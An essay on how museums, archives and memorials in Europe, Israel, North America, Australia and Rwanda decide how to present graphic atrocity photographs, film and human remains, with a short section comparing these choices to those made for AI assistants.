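# How museums and archives present graphic atrocity material, and what AI assistants can learn from them

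## What the material is and who keeps it

Holocaust museums, genocide archives and war-crimes documentation projects keep photographs, film, documents, testimony, objects and human remains from mass violence. Much of this material is graphic, and some of it is propaganda made by the perpetrators. The people who run these institutions have to decide how much of it the public should see. Companies that build AI assistants now make similar decisions, because users ask the assistants about the same events. The longest record of such decisions concerns the Holocaust, the persecution and murder of about six million Jews by Nazi Germany and its collaborators.

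### Kinds of material

An atrocity image is a photograph or film that shows mass violence, its victims or its immediate aftermath. It matters who took it, and often the perpetrators did. A perpetrator photograph is one taken by the people who committed the crime or by someone working for them, and it need not show violence. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington holds an album of 116 pictures taken in and around Auschwitz, the Nazi camp complex in occupied Poland, between May 1944 and January 1945. Many show camp officers and staff at ceremonies and social gatherings. An anonymous donor gave the album to the museum in 2007, and it did not contain its owner's name. Museum experts worked out from the pictures that it had belonged to Karl Höcker, who appears on almost every page. He was an officer of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps. Without the experts' work,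 a viewer might see much of the album as snapshots of people in uniform enjoying themselves.

Some perpetrator photographs survive only because prisoners saved them. According to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Pictures taken by the SS*, two Poles in the camp's photography studio stole 52 negatives by an SS man who had photographed the building of the crematoria. They buried the negatives near a barracks, and after the war one of them led investigators there. Two other Poles rescued nearly 39,000 prints of prisoners' identification portraits. Archivists call this kind of history provenance, meaning the record of who made an item, when, where and why, and how it reached its present holder.

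Victims also took pictures, in secret and very rarely. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and museum, describes four photographs from the summer of 1944 as the only ones that depict the killing process at the Auschwitz-Birkenau gas chambers. They came from members of the Sonderkommando, Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to empty the gas chambers and destroy the bodies. One photograph shows a group of naked women outdoors, and two show the burning of corpses. The other shows only the dark shapes of trees, because the photographer had no time to aim. The film left the camp in a toothpaste tube, according to the Holocaust Memorial Day Trust's *The Sonderkommando*. An accompanying note dated 4 September 1944 contained a request for more film and an explanation of what the pictures showed. Without that explanation, a viewer of the photograph of the women could not tell where they were going,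 because the gas chambers are outside the frame.

Liberation footage is the film that Allied cameramen shot when they reached the Nazi camps in 1944 and 1945. The crews arrived with no idea of what they would record, according to *German Concentration Camps Factual Survey* (2014), the Berlin film festival's note on the official British film of the camps. British Army cameramen entered Bergen-Belsen, in northern Germany, on 15 April 1945, and army film crews stayed in the area for weeks, writing shot sheets as they went. One sheet, in the newsreel archive of Learning on Screen (1945), describes the footage roll by roll. A bulldozer digs mass graves while former prisoners watch, and then SS women bury the dead under orders. The cameraman also reports that these guards had been cruel to the women in the camp, but he marks this as hearsay with the words "I understand from the women".

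Propaganda is material that a regime makes to win support for itself or its war. During the Second World War, British audiences watched German film of the invasion of the Soviet Union, and the Ministry of Information, the department responsible for British propaganda and film censorship, collected their reactions. Many people found the film unconvincing because it showed no German dead and the German guns never missed. It still left an impression of German military efficiency and had "a chastening effect on many audiences".

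Testimony is an account by someone who was there. Alter Fajnzylberg, a survivor of the Sonderkommando, later described how the four secret photographs were taken, which the pictures themselves don't show. He said that several prisoners watched out for the SS at the entrance to the gas chamber of Crematorium V while a Greek Jew named Alex took out the camera.

Human remains and belongings raise a different difficulty because they come from the victims themselves rather than representing them. The museum at Auschwitz displays victims' hair, as well as suitcases and shoes that were among the last things they owned.

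The newest material is phone video. Witnesses and fighters in the Syrian civil war posted huge amounts of it online, and the Syrian Archive, which activists founded in 2014, collects and verifies it. The people in these videos may still be alive and recognisable, and thousands of strangers may have watched a video before any archivist sees it.

### Museums, archives and documentation projects

Museum staff select a small part of what they hold and arrange it for visitors, many of whom arrive knowing little, so most of their work is deciding what to leave out. Archivists keep material and give people access to it. They want the whole record, including the repetitive and repellent parts, together with its provenance, and they can set conditions on who uses it. Documentation projects gather evidence for courts and for the historical record. Their staff have to be able to show where a file came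 from and that nobody has altered it, and they might never display it to the public. Large institutions combine these jobs. Yad Vashem and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington, for example, both run archives as well as exhibitions.

The Belsen film served all of these purposes in turn. Szczetnikowicz (2006), in *British Newsreels and the Plight of European Jews, 1933-1945*, follows it from the cinemas, which showed it from 30 April 1945, to the trial of the Belsen staff at Lüneburg that autumn, where prosecutors used it as evidence. The same footage went into a longer official documentary about the camps, for which Alfred Hitchcock advised on the editing. The documentary then sat in the Imperial War Museum in London for almost forty years, and hardly anyone watched it. It reached audiences in the 1980s, still unfinished, and became known as *Memory of the Camps*.

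### Atrocity images as proof in 1945

The public was shown atrocity images before 1945. The Ministry of Information's *Public Reactions to the R.A.F. Exhibition of Bomb Damage on Germany* (1943) also covers a "Nazi Atrocity Exhibition" that ran in Doncaster that February. The Ministry's *Reactions to atrocity photographs at aerodrome sites* describes a separate occasion when officials tested photographs of German crimes in Russia on construction workers. People questioned in one region seem to have suspected "fakes", while Londoners apparently accepted the pictures as genuine but felt no special shock.

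The camp pictures therefore had to overcome public disbelief. Szczetnikowicz records that on 3 January 1945 a British propaganda officer wrote that the British and American publics were still not willing to believe in the scale of German atrocities. When the heads of the five British newsreel companies saw the first American camp footage in April, two of them feared a "boomerang effect", in which unconvincing pictures could make viewers doubt the whole story. A third wanted to use the film at once, without the autopsies.

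Their caution did not last. General Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, visited the camp at Ohrdruf on 12 April and wanted as many witnesses as possible. British politicians went to Buchenwald. Kushner (2017), in *The Holocaust in the British imagination*, notes that Churchill wanted "unbelievers" among them. The cameramen filmed in ways meant to prove the footage was real. They panned across the camp without a break so that nobody could allege trick editing, and at Buchenwald they kept the visiting politicians in shot. At Belsen a newsreel crew recorded sound interviews with British officers and SS staff, and filmed the camp doctor Fritz Klein standing at the edge of a mass grave. British Paramount called its item "Proof Positive". In a newsreel script that Learning on Screen preserves, the narrator says, "with my own eyes I saw scores of these living skeletons". According to History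 Today's *VE Day*, the *Daily Express* displayed photographs in Trafalgar Square and at its Fleet Street office, with cards reading "SEEING IS BELIEVING".

Mulder (2014), in *Visualizing the Holocaust*, a master's thesis on museum practice, reports that 81 percent of the British public believed the atrocity stories in April 1945, after newspapers had published the pictures widely, up from 37 percent six months earlier. Mulder takes these figures from Zelizer's history of the liberation photographs, *Remembering to Forget*, rather than from the polls themselves. American polls are a reason for caution about the British figures. The pollster Gallup (1944), in *Three In Every Four In U. S. Think Nazi Cruelty Stories True*, found that belief was already widespread in December 1944, months before American troops reached Ohrdruf. Gallup (1945), in *84 Per Cent Believe the German Atrocity Stories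 Are True*, reported a share of 84 percent the following May, a rise of less than ten points, compared with 44 points in Britain.

The difference between the two countries may be real, or the pollsters may have asked different questions. Radio reports and the politicians' accounts also reached the British public in those weeks, so the pictures were not the only influence, though they were probably an important one. Mass-Observation, an organisation that recorded everyday opinion in Britain, spoke to someone who kept overhearing people in shops and buses say "it must be true, because I've seen the picture".

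Because film carried so much weight as proof, crimes the cameras had missed were easier to doubt or overlook. The SS had evacuated most of the prisoners from Auschwitz before Soviet troops arrived, so the Soviet film that the court at Lüneburg watched showed only traces of what had happened there. Survivors testified about the gas chambers. Szczetnikowicz finds that the presiding officers remained sceptical of these witnesses, and that the judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, suggested in his summing-up that their feelings might have led them to elaborate. Belsen, where typhus and starvation had killed tens of thousands, became the British public's idea of the worst the Nazis had done. The killing centres in Poland, of which there was far less film, received less attention.

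### What to show, to whom, and with what framing

Editors and officials in 1945 had to settle questions that curators still argue over, including what to show. London newspapers mostly chose the less gruesome prints but still expected complaints. The *Daily Mail* received one letter of objection and hundreds of approval. Yet History Today's *Britain's Witnesses to Buchenwald* describes a public already growing "numbed" within a week or so, with some people turning away from the pictures. Many museums have since moved away from large atrocity images.

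Another question is who should see the material. British cinemas barred children from the Belsen films. The novelist Alan Garner, then ten, got in without paying by a route the local children knew, and watched the film four times. Kushner quotes him as saying later, "It was right for us to see this". By contrast, British military police made German civilians in the town of Minden queue for the camp film, and in the British zone they turned back those who tried to leave early.

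Framing is everything around an item that guides how people understand it, including its caption, size, position, order and commentary. Genuine film can carry a false caption. On 16 April 1945, Pathé released what appear to be scenes from Ohrdruf with a commentary about Hadamar, an institution where the Nazis killed disabled people. Cropping can also mislead. Most reproductions of the Sonderkommando photographs cut out the black border, which is the dark interior where the photographer hid while taking them. Yad Vashem argues that the crop makes it look as if someone had walked about freely with a camera.

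The most serious framing failure of 1945 was that the special newsreels of 30 April and 3 May never mentioned Jews. A British cameraman at Belsen had written on a caption sheet that the inmates were "mostly Jews whose crime lay in the fact that they were Jews". Kushner argues that officials feared audiences would feel less sympathy, and be less likely to believe the reports, if they knew who most of the victims were. Szczetnikowicz puts more weight on antisemitism in Britain and on the post-war aims of the British and American governments, which wanted to stress German guilt. Under either explanation, the information was in the provenance record and somebody chose not to pass it on. The pictures convinced people that the crime was real but left them with a poor understanding of its nature.

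### How an AI assistant comes to face these questions

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system that answers questions and may also read or produce images. The company that develops it trains a model on very large amounts of text and usually pictures. The assistant composes each answer when a user asks, whereas a museum prepares an exhibition in advance. People now ask chatbots about the Holocaust. A student who asks what British troops found at Belsen will get an account with more or less physical detail. Someone writing an essay may want a passage from a Nazi speech, which the assistant can quote alone or with an explanation of what is false in it. Another user may upload an old photograph of women among trees and ask what is going on. The answer is in effect a caption, and the assistant can make the same errors in it that Pathé's editors could. Someone else may ask for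 a picture of a gas chamber. The result would be a generated image that no camera or witness recorded, so it would lack the value as evidence that the cameramen of 1945 worked hard to secure.

Developers write policies for such cases on what the assistant should provide, withhold or handle with care. They apply these policies through training, standing instructions to the model, and separate filters that check requests or answers. Under these policies, an assistant will sometimes refuse a request in whole or in part. For example, it might describe the Belsen graves in words but decline to draw them.

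## Deciding what to show

A museum can explain a mass killing with photographs of the killing, with other pictures and objects, or with words alone. Yad Vashem, the Imperial War Museum in London and the Memorial de Caen, a war museum in northern France, all rebuilt their Holocaust galleries between 2005 and 2025. Their staff had much the same photographs to choose from but made different decisions.

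### Caen, London and Jerusalem

Until 2025, the museum in Caen displayed life-size photographs of the camps and of mass executions in darkened rooms. The galleries that replaced them that April are almost entirely white and contain no photographs of killings. AFP's news report *Museums rethink how the Holocaust should be shown* (2025) gives the reasons. Tal Bruttmann, the historian who advised the museum, said the massive use of such pictures at the end of the war had made people forget that it "is not normal to show" murder and humiliation so graphically. Kleber Arhoul, the museum's director, saw "no obligation" to display extreme violence to show how completely the Nazis denied their victims' humanity.

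Caen stopped showing the pictures but still covers the subject in two new rooms. One covers the death camps, the mass shootings and the mobile gas vans. The other covers the camps where prisoners died of forced labour, hunger and disease.

Historians at the Imperial War Museum had the same debate and kept the graphic images. James Bulgin, who heads the museum's Holocaust galleries, agrees with much of the criticism behind the Caen design. He told AFP that the previous generation of museums used these pictures to reinforce the horror, and that this denied the people in them "any capacity for agency or respect or identity". But he argued that the images are part of the historical record and a museum can't suppress their existence. They are also on YouTube and Vimeo without a curator's explanation, so he and his colleagues feared that leaving them out could help misinformation.

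The London galleries, which opened in 2021, therefore show graphic photographs at a small size, some on panels that visitors have to turn over. According to the Museums Association, the designers also replaced piles of artefacts with small individual objects, and used new film of the killing sites today instead of models of the camps. These objects and films also make the crime concrete, so the galleries rely less on atrocity images.

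Yad Vashem's museum displays pictures of mass executions, but "they are not gigantic", the Israeli historian Robert Rozett told AFP, and the hardest ones get no special emphasis. For the 1941 massacre at Babi Yar, near Kyiv, the museum shows the aftermath instead of the shooting. Its pictures of the mass graves show the victims' clothes strewn on the ground, but not the bodies. Yad Vashem's earlier building, used for more than forty years, relied much more on photographs. Metzger recalls in *The Story Behind the Photograph* that visitors there walked between walls covered with them, and that they were almost the only means of telling the story.

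All three museums have given up walls of enlarged atrocity photographs, but they still disagree about whether a photograph of a killing can do something that no other exhibit can. Bulgin's point about the internet is a good argument against the idea that a museum can protect the dead from being stared at by taking their pictures down. It is a weaker reason for hanging any particular picture, since a curator could warn visitors about misleading photographs online without displaying one. None of the people AFP interviewed cited research on what visitors learned from either kind of gallery. The museums' choices seem to rest on judgements about respect and on long experience of teaching.

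Other professionals lean towards London's view, at least in North America. Mulder interviewed staff at six Holocaust institutions in the United States and Canada. Five used atrocity images, and the sixth had no exhibition open at the time and no rule against using them. Four of the six people thought the pictures were important for teaching the subject fully. One was largely against them and argued that eleven-year-olds could learn that the Holocaust was bad without seeing them. There was some worry among the supporters that visitors would shut down emotionally and take in nothing else. The interviewees had volunteered through a mailing list, and six people are too few to represent the profession.

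A curator who leaves out graphic pictures still has to decide what to show instead. Umbach and Mills (2023), in *Teaching with images*, examined 30 history textbooks used in British schools and found that the most common Holocaust photographs show the gate at Auschwitz and the railway tracks at Birkenau, usually with nobody in them. Photographs of deportations were almost absent. Only one book, from University College London, included any picture by a Jewish photographer. A nervous publisher might prefer a photograph of the gate because it isn't gruesome, but it doesn't show pupils the people who died in the camp.

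### The necessity rule

The best-known written rule on the subject is in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Guidelines for Teaching About the Holocaust*, which tell teachers to use graphic material judiciously and "only to the extent necessary to achieve the lesson objective". The guidelines also tell them to try to avoid images and texts that exploit students' emotional vulnerability or that might seem disrespectful to the victims.

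A companion rule is that the teacher should not avoid an important topic just because the pictures of it are graphic, but should find another approach, such as a different medium. Without this rule, a teacher could satisfy the necessity rule by skipping the gas chambers altogether. The Caen galleries are a large-scale example of covering a graphic topic another way.

The museum recommends teaching the history through survivor testimony and a variety of primary sources. It rejects simulations, in which students act out experiences from the Holocaust, as "pedagogically unsound" because they can leave students thinking they know what the suffering was like. A substitute for a graphic picture can therefore do more harm than the picture.

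The necessity rule is weak because it depends entirely on the objective. A teacher who aims "to convey the horror" can call almost any photograph necessary, while one who wants students to know the dates needs none. The rule limits the choice only if the teacher sets the objective before looking through the photographs and makes it narrow enough that a photograph could be unnecessary. It is also harder to apply in a gallery than in a classroom, because a teacher knows the class and the purpose of the day's lesson, whereas a museum has thousands of visitors with different reasons for coming. Bruttmann, Bulgin and Rozett could therefore each plausibly say that their museum follows the rule.

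### One photograph from Šķēde

In December 1941, German SS men and police, with local collaborators, shot 2,750 Jewish men, women and children on a beach at Šķēde, near Liepāja in Latvia. Twelve photographs document the massacre. Hébert discusses one of them in *Not to Tiptoe Away in the Face of Suffering*. The photographer was probably Carl-Emil Strott, an officer of the SS security service, who apparently walked among the people about to die with a whip in his hand. In the photograph, four women are paying attention to him. Beside them, a ten-year-old girl, Sorella Epstein, is trying to hide her face from the camera.

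Suppose a teacher is planning a lesson on the mass shootings of 1941 and wants students to learn that the Nazis murdered many Jews near their homes, with local help, before the death camps were in full operation. The teacher has to ask what this photograph would add. It shows five people out of 2,750. It doesn't show the shooting, and a student couldn't tell from it who the collaborators were. Two sentences of text and a map would teach this better, so the photograph fails this test.

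The result changes if the lesson is about how perpetrators used cameras. Hébert describes cameras as weapons that deepened the victims' humiliation, and as a privilege of the photographer's power over them. The photograph is then part of the crime the students are studying, and any verbal description of it would already contain an interpretation. Hébert does not know whether Sorella hid her face out of despair, terror, shame or all three, and students who see the picture can at least see how little can be concluded from it. This is a fair argument that the photograph is necessary, but "only to the extent" still applies, which here means showing one picture from the set of twelve, for as long as the discussion needs it.

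The teacher also has to consider whether showing the picture would be exploitative or disrespectful. A frightened child is the sort of subject that overwhelms a class, so the teacher would need a better reason for choosing this picture than its power to upset people. Respect is the harder problem. Viewers of most atrocity images can only guess what the people in them would have wanted, but Sorella Epstein was visibly trying not to be photographed. Hébert writes, "Today she hides her face from us," and still sets out to justify looking, though a teacher could reasonably decide not to show the picture.

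If so, the companion rule applies, and the massacre stays in the lesson. The teacher can give Sorella's name and age, explain what Strott was doing, and tell the class that a photograph exists and why they won't see it. Students would learn a good deal about perpetrators' use of cameras, but they couldn't check the teacher's account against the picture.

### The case for taking the photographs down

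Some scholars think the default should be not to show such pictures. In *Choosing Not to Look*, the historian Crane (2008) questioned whether displaying Holocaust atrocity photographs is the best way to teach the history. She accepted that the pictures had been important testimony to Nazi crimes but, according to Mulder, asked whether they might now have served their purpose as evidence and as material for moral lessons. She wrote that they have become "atrocious objects of banal attention". Later generations have seen a few of them so often that they feel familiar with the Holocaust, and this feeling may keep students from engaging with the history.

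She proposed to treat the photographs as something close to sacred, remove them from general view and "repatriate" them to the places where they were taken. The model is a 1990 American law that gives Native American descendants and tribes rights to human remains, funerary objects and sacred objects. The comparison has some appeal, because a picture of someone at the moment of death does seem to be more than an illustration. But photographs, unlike skeletons, can be copied. If an archive in Washington sent its print of Sorella Epstein to Latvia, every digital copy would stay where it was. It is also unclear who should receive the pictures, because the Nazis and their collaborators destroyed many of the communities to which these victims belonged, and surviving relatives may live on other continents.

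The concern about consent holds with or without the repatriation plan. Hébert points out that a viewer takes the position of the photographer, who in these cases was an abuser, and that the victims could not have consented, even when they looked straight at the lens. The Times of Israel's *Is it ethical to show Holocaust images* reports that some critics go further, arguing that anyone who views a perpetrator's photograph dehumanises its subject again.

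Susie Linfield wrote *The Cruel Radiance*, a book on photography and political violence. In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *Proactive Looking* (2010), she accepts that the Nazi photographers meant to humiliate their victims. But photographs often reveal things their makers did not intend, including the victims' suffering and the cruelty of the people behind the camera, and she thinks viewers ought to look at both. The Šķēde picture supports her point because, whatever Strott wanted from it, it shows a child refusing to cooperate.

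The most detailed defence of looking at atrocity images concerns four photographs that members of the Sonderkommando took in secret at Birkenau. The art historian Georges Didi-Huberman wrote an essay for the catalogue of a 2001 Paris exhibition that displayed them, and two writers, Gérard Wajcman and Elisabeth Pagnoux, attacked the essay. *The Special Case of Four Auschwitz Photographs* (Crane, 2008) reviews the dispute. The critics feared that Holocaust deniers would exploit the pictures' lack of clarity, that some visitors would come for the thrill, and that four chance moments would come to represent the whole genocide. Many of the critics admired Claude Lanzmann's film *Shoah* (1985), which uses witnesses and footage of the sites but no archive pictures.

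Didi-Huberman replied that people have to imagine an event to know it. By imagining, he meant the work of studying the four pictures together, in sequence and with their black borders, and asking what the photographer could see and what risk he was running. He did not mean pretending to feel what the prisoners felt. Didi-Huberman also thought his opponents had set an impossible standard. No picture can show the whole of the Holocaust, so anyone who demands one that does will end up rejecting every picture.

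His case is very strong for these four pictures, because the prisoners risked their lives so that people outside would see them. Locking them away would go against the plainest statement of victims' wishes for any atrocity image. His case does not apply to Strott's photograph, which, as far as anyone knows, no victim wanted. A policy on atrocity images that ignores who made them will get one of these two cases wrong.

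Crane's worry about familiarity is partly a question of fact, and there is little evidence to settle it. Mulder cites the critic Susan Sontag, who argued in *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003) that shocking pictures make distant suffering real to safe people who might prefer to ignore it. In the 1970s Sontag had worried that such pictures eventually numb viewers. The cultural historian Bernd Hüppauf thinks this has happened with the few Holocaust photographs that publishers reprint constantly, which he says no longer make anyone want to look away. The historian Barbie Zelizer argued that familiarity with these photographs even makes it easier to ignore present suffering, though she also admitted that scholars don't fully understand how images help people remember events they never experienced. Perhaps a picture becomes less shocking each time people see it, in which case curators should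 show fewer of the famous ones, but they wouldn't have to remove them all.

*Is it ethical to show Holocaust images*, an essay published in The Conversation and the Times of Israel, concludes that "choosing not to look" is not the best answer, provided that museums give photographs the same care as their other artefacts and tell viewers what they need to know to understand what they are seeing. Crane herself has since worked on ways of using the pictures. White, Crane and Weinhold urge extreme caution in *Dehumanization and Incitement*, a handout for teachers, and ask whether showing victims without their consent victimises them again. But the handout is full of photographs and exercises for reading them. One photograph, of a 1930 lynching in Indiana, is cropped so that the two dead teenagers are out of the frame and only the cheerful crowd remains. The lesson is about the crowd, so the necessity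 rule would support the crop, as long as students know the photograph has been cropped.

### Naked victims at Yad Vashem

In 1995, the question of dignity led to a public dispute over Yad Vashem's exhibition. The exhibition, then 23 years old, included a few photographs of naked victims, some on the way to their deaths. Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews asked the museum to take the photographs down.

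The people who objected had different reasons. Mulder recounts from the *New York Times* that Orthodox rabbis called the photographs an offence to the living, because it is sinful to look at naked bodies. This objection concerns the visitor's duty and would apply even if the victims had agreed to be shown. A man whose parents died at Sobibor, a death camp in Poland, spoke about the dead. He said that if a museum showed his mother naked and frightened just before her death, he would do anything "to get her off the wall".

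Chaim Miller, Jerusalem's deputy mayor, called for a boycott and threatened the museum's finances. He also argued that "the Holocaust does not need nudity to make it more shocking," according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Yad Vashem Rejects Request to Remove Photos of Naked Victims*. He was in effect saying that the nudity was unnecessary, which would carry weight if the museum had put up the pictures to shock.

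Avner Shalev, the museum's chairman, gave a different reason for displaying the photographs. He said they showed how the Nazis took millions of people to their deaths, and that he had no authority to hide the truth or make it more attractive. Eva Lux Braun, a survivor of Auschwitz, supported the display in a letter to the *Jerusalem Post*, writing, "We could not cover our nakedness then. Don't cover it up now." She thought the indecency lay in what had happened, which the photographs only recorded, and that protecting the victims' modesty would conceal something the Nazis had done to them and to her.

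Yad Vashem refused the request. Accounts of what happened later conflict. The Forward's *Yad Vashem Broadens Holocaust Story by Reaching Out to Haredim* says the museum eventually gave in and removed the photographs. In Yated Ne'eman, an Orthodox newspaper, the psychotherapist Meir Wikler writes that the new museum of 2005 also displayed pictures of women whom the killers had forced to undress. Officials defended the pictures as necessary to document Nazi brutality, and a critic replied that other pictures documented it perfectly well. Wikler says the officials took them down more than a year after the opening, when the critic asked how they would feel if one of the women were their own grandmother. Cidor's *Jerusalem Post* article *Whose Holocaust is it* instead describes a special route that lets Haredi visitors bypass the photographs, so at least some must still have been on display.

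The writers may have had different pictures in mind, since the old and new museums did not have the same exhibits. Yad Vashem seems to have held firm in 1995 and made some concession afterwards. If Wikler is right about the grandmother, the argument that finally persuaded officials was the one the man from the Sobibor family had made at the start. They found it harder to answer an objection about a particular woman with grandchildren than a general complaint about modesty.

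### What survivors asked for

Neither Braun nor her opponents were typical of survivors everywhere. Michael Berenbaum, who oversaw the creation of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, compared experiences with curators in Australia while they were planning a new exhibition. In *Professor Michael Berenbaum*, a Sydney Jewish Museum blog post, the curator Shannon Biederman says she was surprised by the difference between the two museums. Survivors in Washington had wanted graphic content hidden, while the staff had wanted to exhibit it. In Sydney, survivors asked for more graphic material and the staff were generally more cautious.

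Biederman does not report how many survivors took part in either place or which items they discussed, so the contrast is only rough. In both cities, the survivors pushed for something other than what the staff preferred. Their requests may have depended partly on what they had been offered, and the same survivor might have objected to one plan as too lurid and to another as too timid. In London, Bulgin's team consulted an "enormous range" of Jewish groups and found near-consensus in favour of using the footage.

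In Sydney, Berenbaum advised that graphic material should not be voyeuristic or demean the victims further. The curators included colour film of the liberation of Dachau because they felt it was necessary, though Biederman found it among the most confronting footage she had seen. They left out milder scenes from the Warsaw ghetto, mainly because these felt voyeuristic on a very large screen.

A museum director or an AI developer who tries to do "what victims want" therefore still has to decide whose wishes count. The people in the photographs are mostly dead and often nameless. Survivors can speak about what happened to them, but Braun and the Washington survivors would have given opposite advice. Relatives have a different kind of claim, which concerns one person. It would be strange to tell a man that his mother's picture must stay up because most survivors in a consultation liked the exhibition.

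It makes more sense to give these wishes different weights. A known wish of the person pictured should count most, as it does with the Sonderkommando photographs. Next, a relative's request about an identified person deserves more weight than a general preference, and an institution can usually grant it easily by choosing another picture. For everything else, consulting survivors is a good way to set the default. This approach won't satisfy someone who believes, as the rabbis did, that nobody should look at such pictures.

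### Human remains in Rwanda

Rwandans have had a similar argument about displaying the bodies themselves. In 1994 Hutu extremists murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in about a hundred days, many of them in churches and schools where they had taken refuge. For several years, the new government left the dead where they had fallen at the churches of Nyamata and Ntarama, south of the capital, sprinkled with lime. Longman (2017) writes in *Symbolic Struggles* that the sites deeply offended survivors, who could not give their relatives a proper burial.

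In 2000 the government let people clear the churches, apparently under pressure from survivors, local communities and the Catholic Church, but it still did not allow a traditional burial at Nyamata. Workers supervised by Ibuka, a survivors' organisation, placed the remains in underground vaults with large openings. Identified victims lay in coffins on the top tier, and visitors could see the other corpses and skeletons from above. Longman calls this a compromise between the families' wish for a decent burial and the government's wish to use the bodies to demonstrate the horror.

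At Ntarama, a guide told Longman in 2002 that sacks of bones were waiting for burial but there was no money for a grave. There was still none in 2005. Later the staff spread the bones over the church floor again, and visitors had to step from bench to bench to avoid treading on them. Most of the names Longman read in the visitors' book at Nyamata were European or American. He concluded that foreigners were the real audience for these sites, which would mean that the families bore the burden of displays meant to teach other people.

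But some survivors wanted the remains above ground. The website Rwandan Memorials cites the researcher Rachel Ibreck's point that survivors did much of the original arranging of the bones. Viebach, in *Mediating ‘Absence-Presence’ at Rwanda’s Genocide Memorials*, studied survivors who clean and preserve the bones. She argues that this care restores dignity to people who died terrible deaths and helps the survivors keep a relationship with them. By contrast, the Justice and Reconciliation Project's *The Location, Identification and Respectful Burial of the Anonymous Victims* reports that many survivors believe their relatives' angry spirits haunt them because the bodies are on display or in anonymous graves. It also finds wide support for identifying and reburying the dead.

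People have both feelings about Murambi, a former technical school where the bodies are nearly whole. In 2012 VOA reported that the remains of about 1,000 people lay on wooden frames in 24 classrooms. The authorities planned to preserve at most 25 for exhibition and bury the rest. Juliette Mukakabanda, whose husband and two sons died there, cleaned the rooms every day. She could not tell whether her family were among the bodies, but she felt they were near. Daniel Haumschild, an American researcher who had spent six months at the site, compared the display to the aftermath of a lynching, in which bodies left in view show the killers' power. Alan McClue, a forensic scientist helping with the preservation, replied that the survivors he had met supported it.

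In April 2025 Rwanda's minister responsible for national unity, Jean-Damascène Bizimana, said that remains at memorials across the country would eventually have to be buried because they were disintegrating. *Rwanda's Genocide Memorials at a Crossroads* (Kamanzi, 2025) reports that the government promised to consult families first and to make video and audio recordings of the remains. With these recordings, the memorials could keep documenting the genocide after the burials, much as Caen still covers the shootings without photographs of them. Some survivors want the dead kept on view to teach later generations, while others think that after thirty years it is time to bury them.

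## Barriers, age limits and warnings

A museum that decides to show a graphic picture can still leave visitors some choice about seeing it. In an opt-in display, visitors have to do something, such as turn a panel, to see the picture. A content warning is a notice that disturbing material follows. Museums also advise parents on how old a child should be to visit. Psychologists have tested warnings quite thoroughly in laboratories, but hardly anyone seems to have tested panels and barriers.

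Mulder's 2014 interviews give limited evidence of what North American institutions do. Of the five institutions that used atrocity images, three limited access to at least some of them. One of the other two is on a college campus and rarely gets children, and the other uses them so seldom that its staff saw no need for a policy. Four of the six interviewees said they warned visitors, but one of these gave no warnings for special exhibitions and another warned only groups that included young people. A fifth, whose institution had no exhibition open, would have warned visitors, and the sixth gave no warnings.

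Mulder wrote to an association with 150 member organisations in the United States alone, and about fifteen people replied. If one of the six institutions had answered differently, the share limiting access would have moved from a half to a third or two-thirds. Mulder interviewed no visitors, so we can't tell from the thesis whether any of the arrangements worked.

### Barriers, panels, side rooms and binders

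One of the larger institutions in Mulder's sample keeps its most graphic images behind a barrier that children can't see over and that adults have to walk up to. The barrier needs no attendant, and it stops a child who has run ahead of the family and can't yet read a sign from seeing the images. But because it sorts people by height, a tall ten-year-old can see over it, a parent can lift up a toddler, and an adult in a wheelchair may be unable to see images meant for adults. Children can also tell that there is something to see when adults peer over it.

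Visitors only have to come closer to see small pictures, like those at the Imperial War Museum and Yad Vashem. Someone walking through quickly may pass a small print without taking it in, and the size makes it easier to look away. But anyone who stops has usually seen the picture before deciding whether to look, and the children at the front of a school group see it most clearly.

The panels in London let visitors choose whether to look, because they have to turn a panel over to see what it shows. According to AFP, the panels often carry a warning, so visitors can read it just before they decide. This is probably the fairest arrangement for an adult visiting alone. It works less well for groups, because children like things that move and one pupil can turn a panel for everybody. Somebody may also leave a panel turned, so that the next visitor sees the material without choosing to.

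Visitors have to leave the main route to enter a side room, so anyone who wants to avoid what is inside can keep walking. A side room can hold a film, which a panel can't, but the sound can carry into the galleries. People can only make a real choice if they know what is in the room before they enter, so it needs a sign at the door.

Another institution in Mulder's sample keeps its atrocity images in a binder for visitors who want to see them. Opening a binder takes more deliberate effort than turning a panel, so hardly anyone will do it by accident. Some visitors will never learn it exists, and others may feel that asking for it makes them look ghoulish. The binder also separates the pictures from the objects and texts the curators built the exhibition around, so visitors don't see them as part of the story.

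All these arrangements are hard to reconcile with the necessity rule, because visitors who leave a necessary picture covered will miss something, and a picture they can skip without missing anything is hard to justify including. The best answer I can think of for a curator is that different visitors need different things. A short text on the outside of the panel can state what happened, which is enough for most purposes, while the photograph inside lets people check the statement and study how the perpetrators behaved. The curators then have to write the outer text so that it makes sense on its own.

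### Screen sizes in Sydney

Film is harder to handle than photographs because it moves, often has sound, and doesn't let visitors know what the next shot will be. When the Sydney Jewish Museum was preparing its new Holocaust exhibition, the staff's most heated debates were about three films. The curator Shannon Biederman explains their decisions on the museum's blog. The museum had small monitors, projections almost two metres high, and some enclosed spaces.

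The film in the section on the ghettos covers the German invasions and the persecution that followed. It is one of the very large projections, and Biederman writes that it "dominates the space". Nobody can walk through the section without seeing it, so the curators cut the Warsaw ghetto scenes that felt voyeuristic at that size. They felt a duty of care to younger visitors, though they did not think the scenes inappropriate in themselves.

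The museum put the liberation footage, including the colour film of Dachau, in a small theatre to the side of the exhibition. Biederman describes the footage as avoidable, though not particularly hidden or small. The museum could show its strongest film on a reasonably large screen because visitors could choose not to enter the theatre.

Biederman was surprised that the museum in Washington does nearly the opposite, showing this footage on a much smaller screen as visitors enter. Its designers made the picture less overwhelming but harder to avoid, whereas Sydney's curators worried less about size and gave visitors a way round it. I think Sydney's arrangement is better for people who already know they don't want to see such film. The advantage of Washington's is that everyone starts the exhibition with the same evidence that American soldiers saw.

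Curators have to consider size and placement together. Moving the Dachau film, unchanged, to the big screen in the ghetto section would have made the exhibition very different. The museum has since closed for redevelopment, so its staff may have to make these decisions again.

### Recommended ages and exhibitions for children

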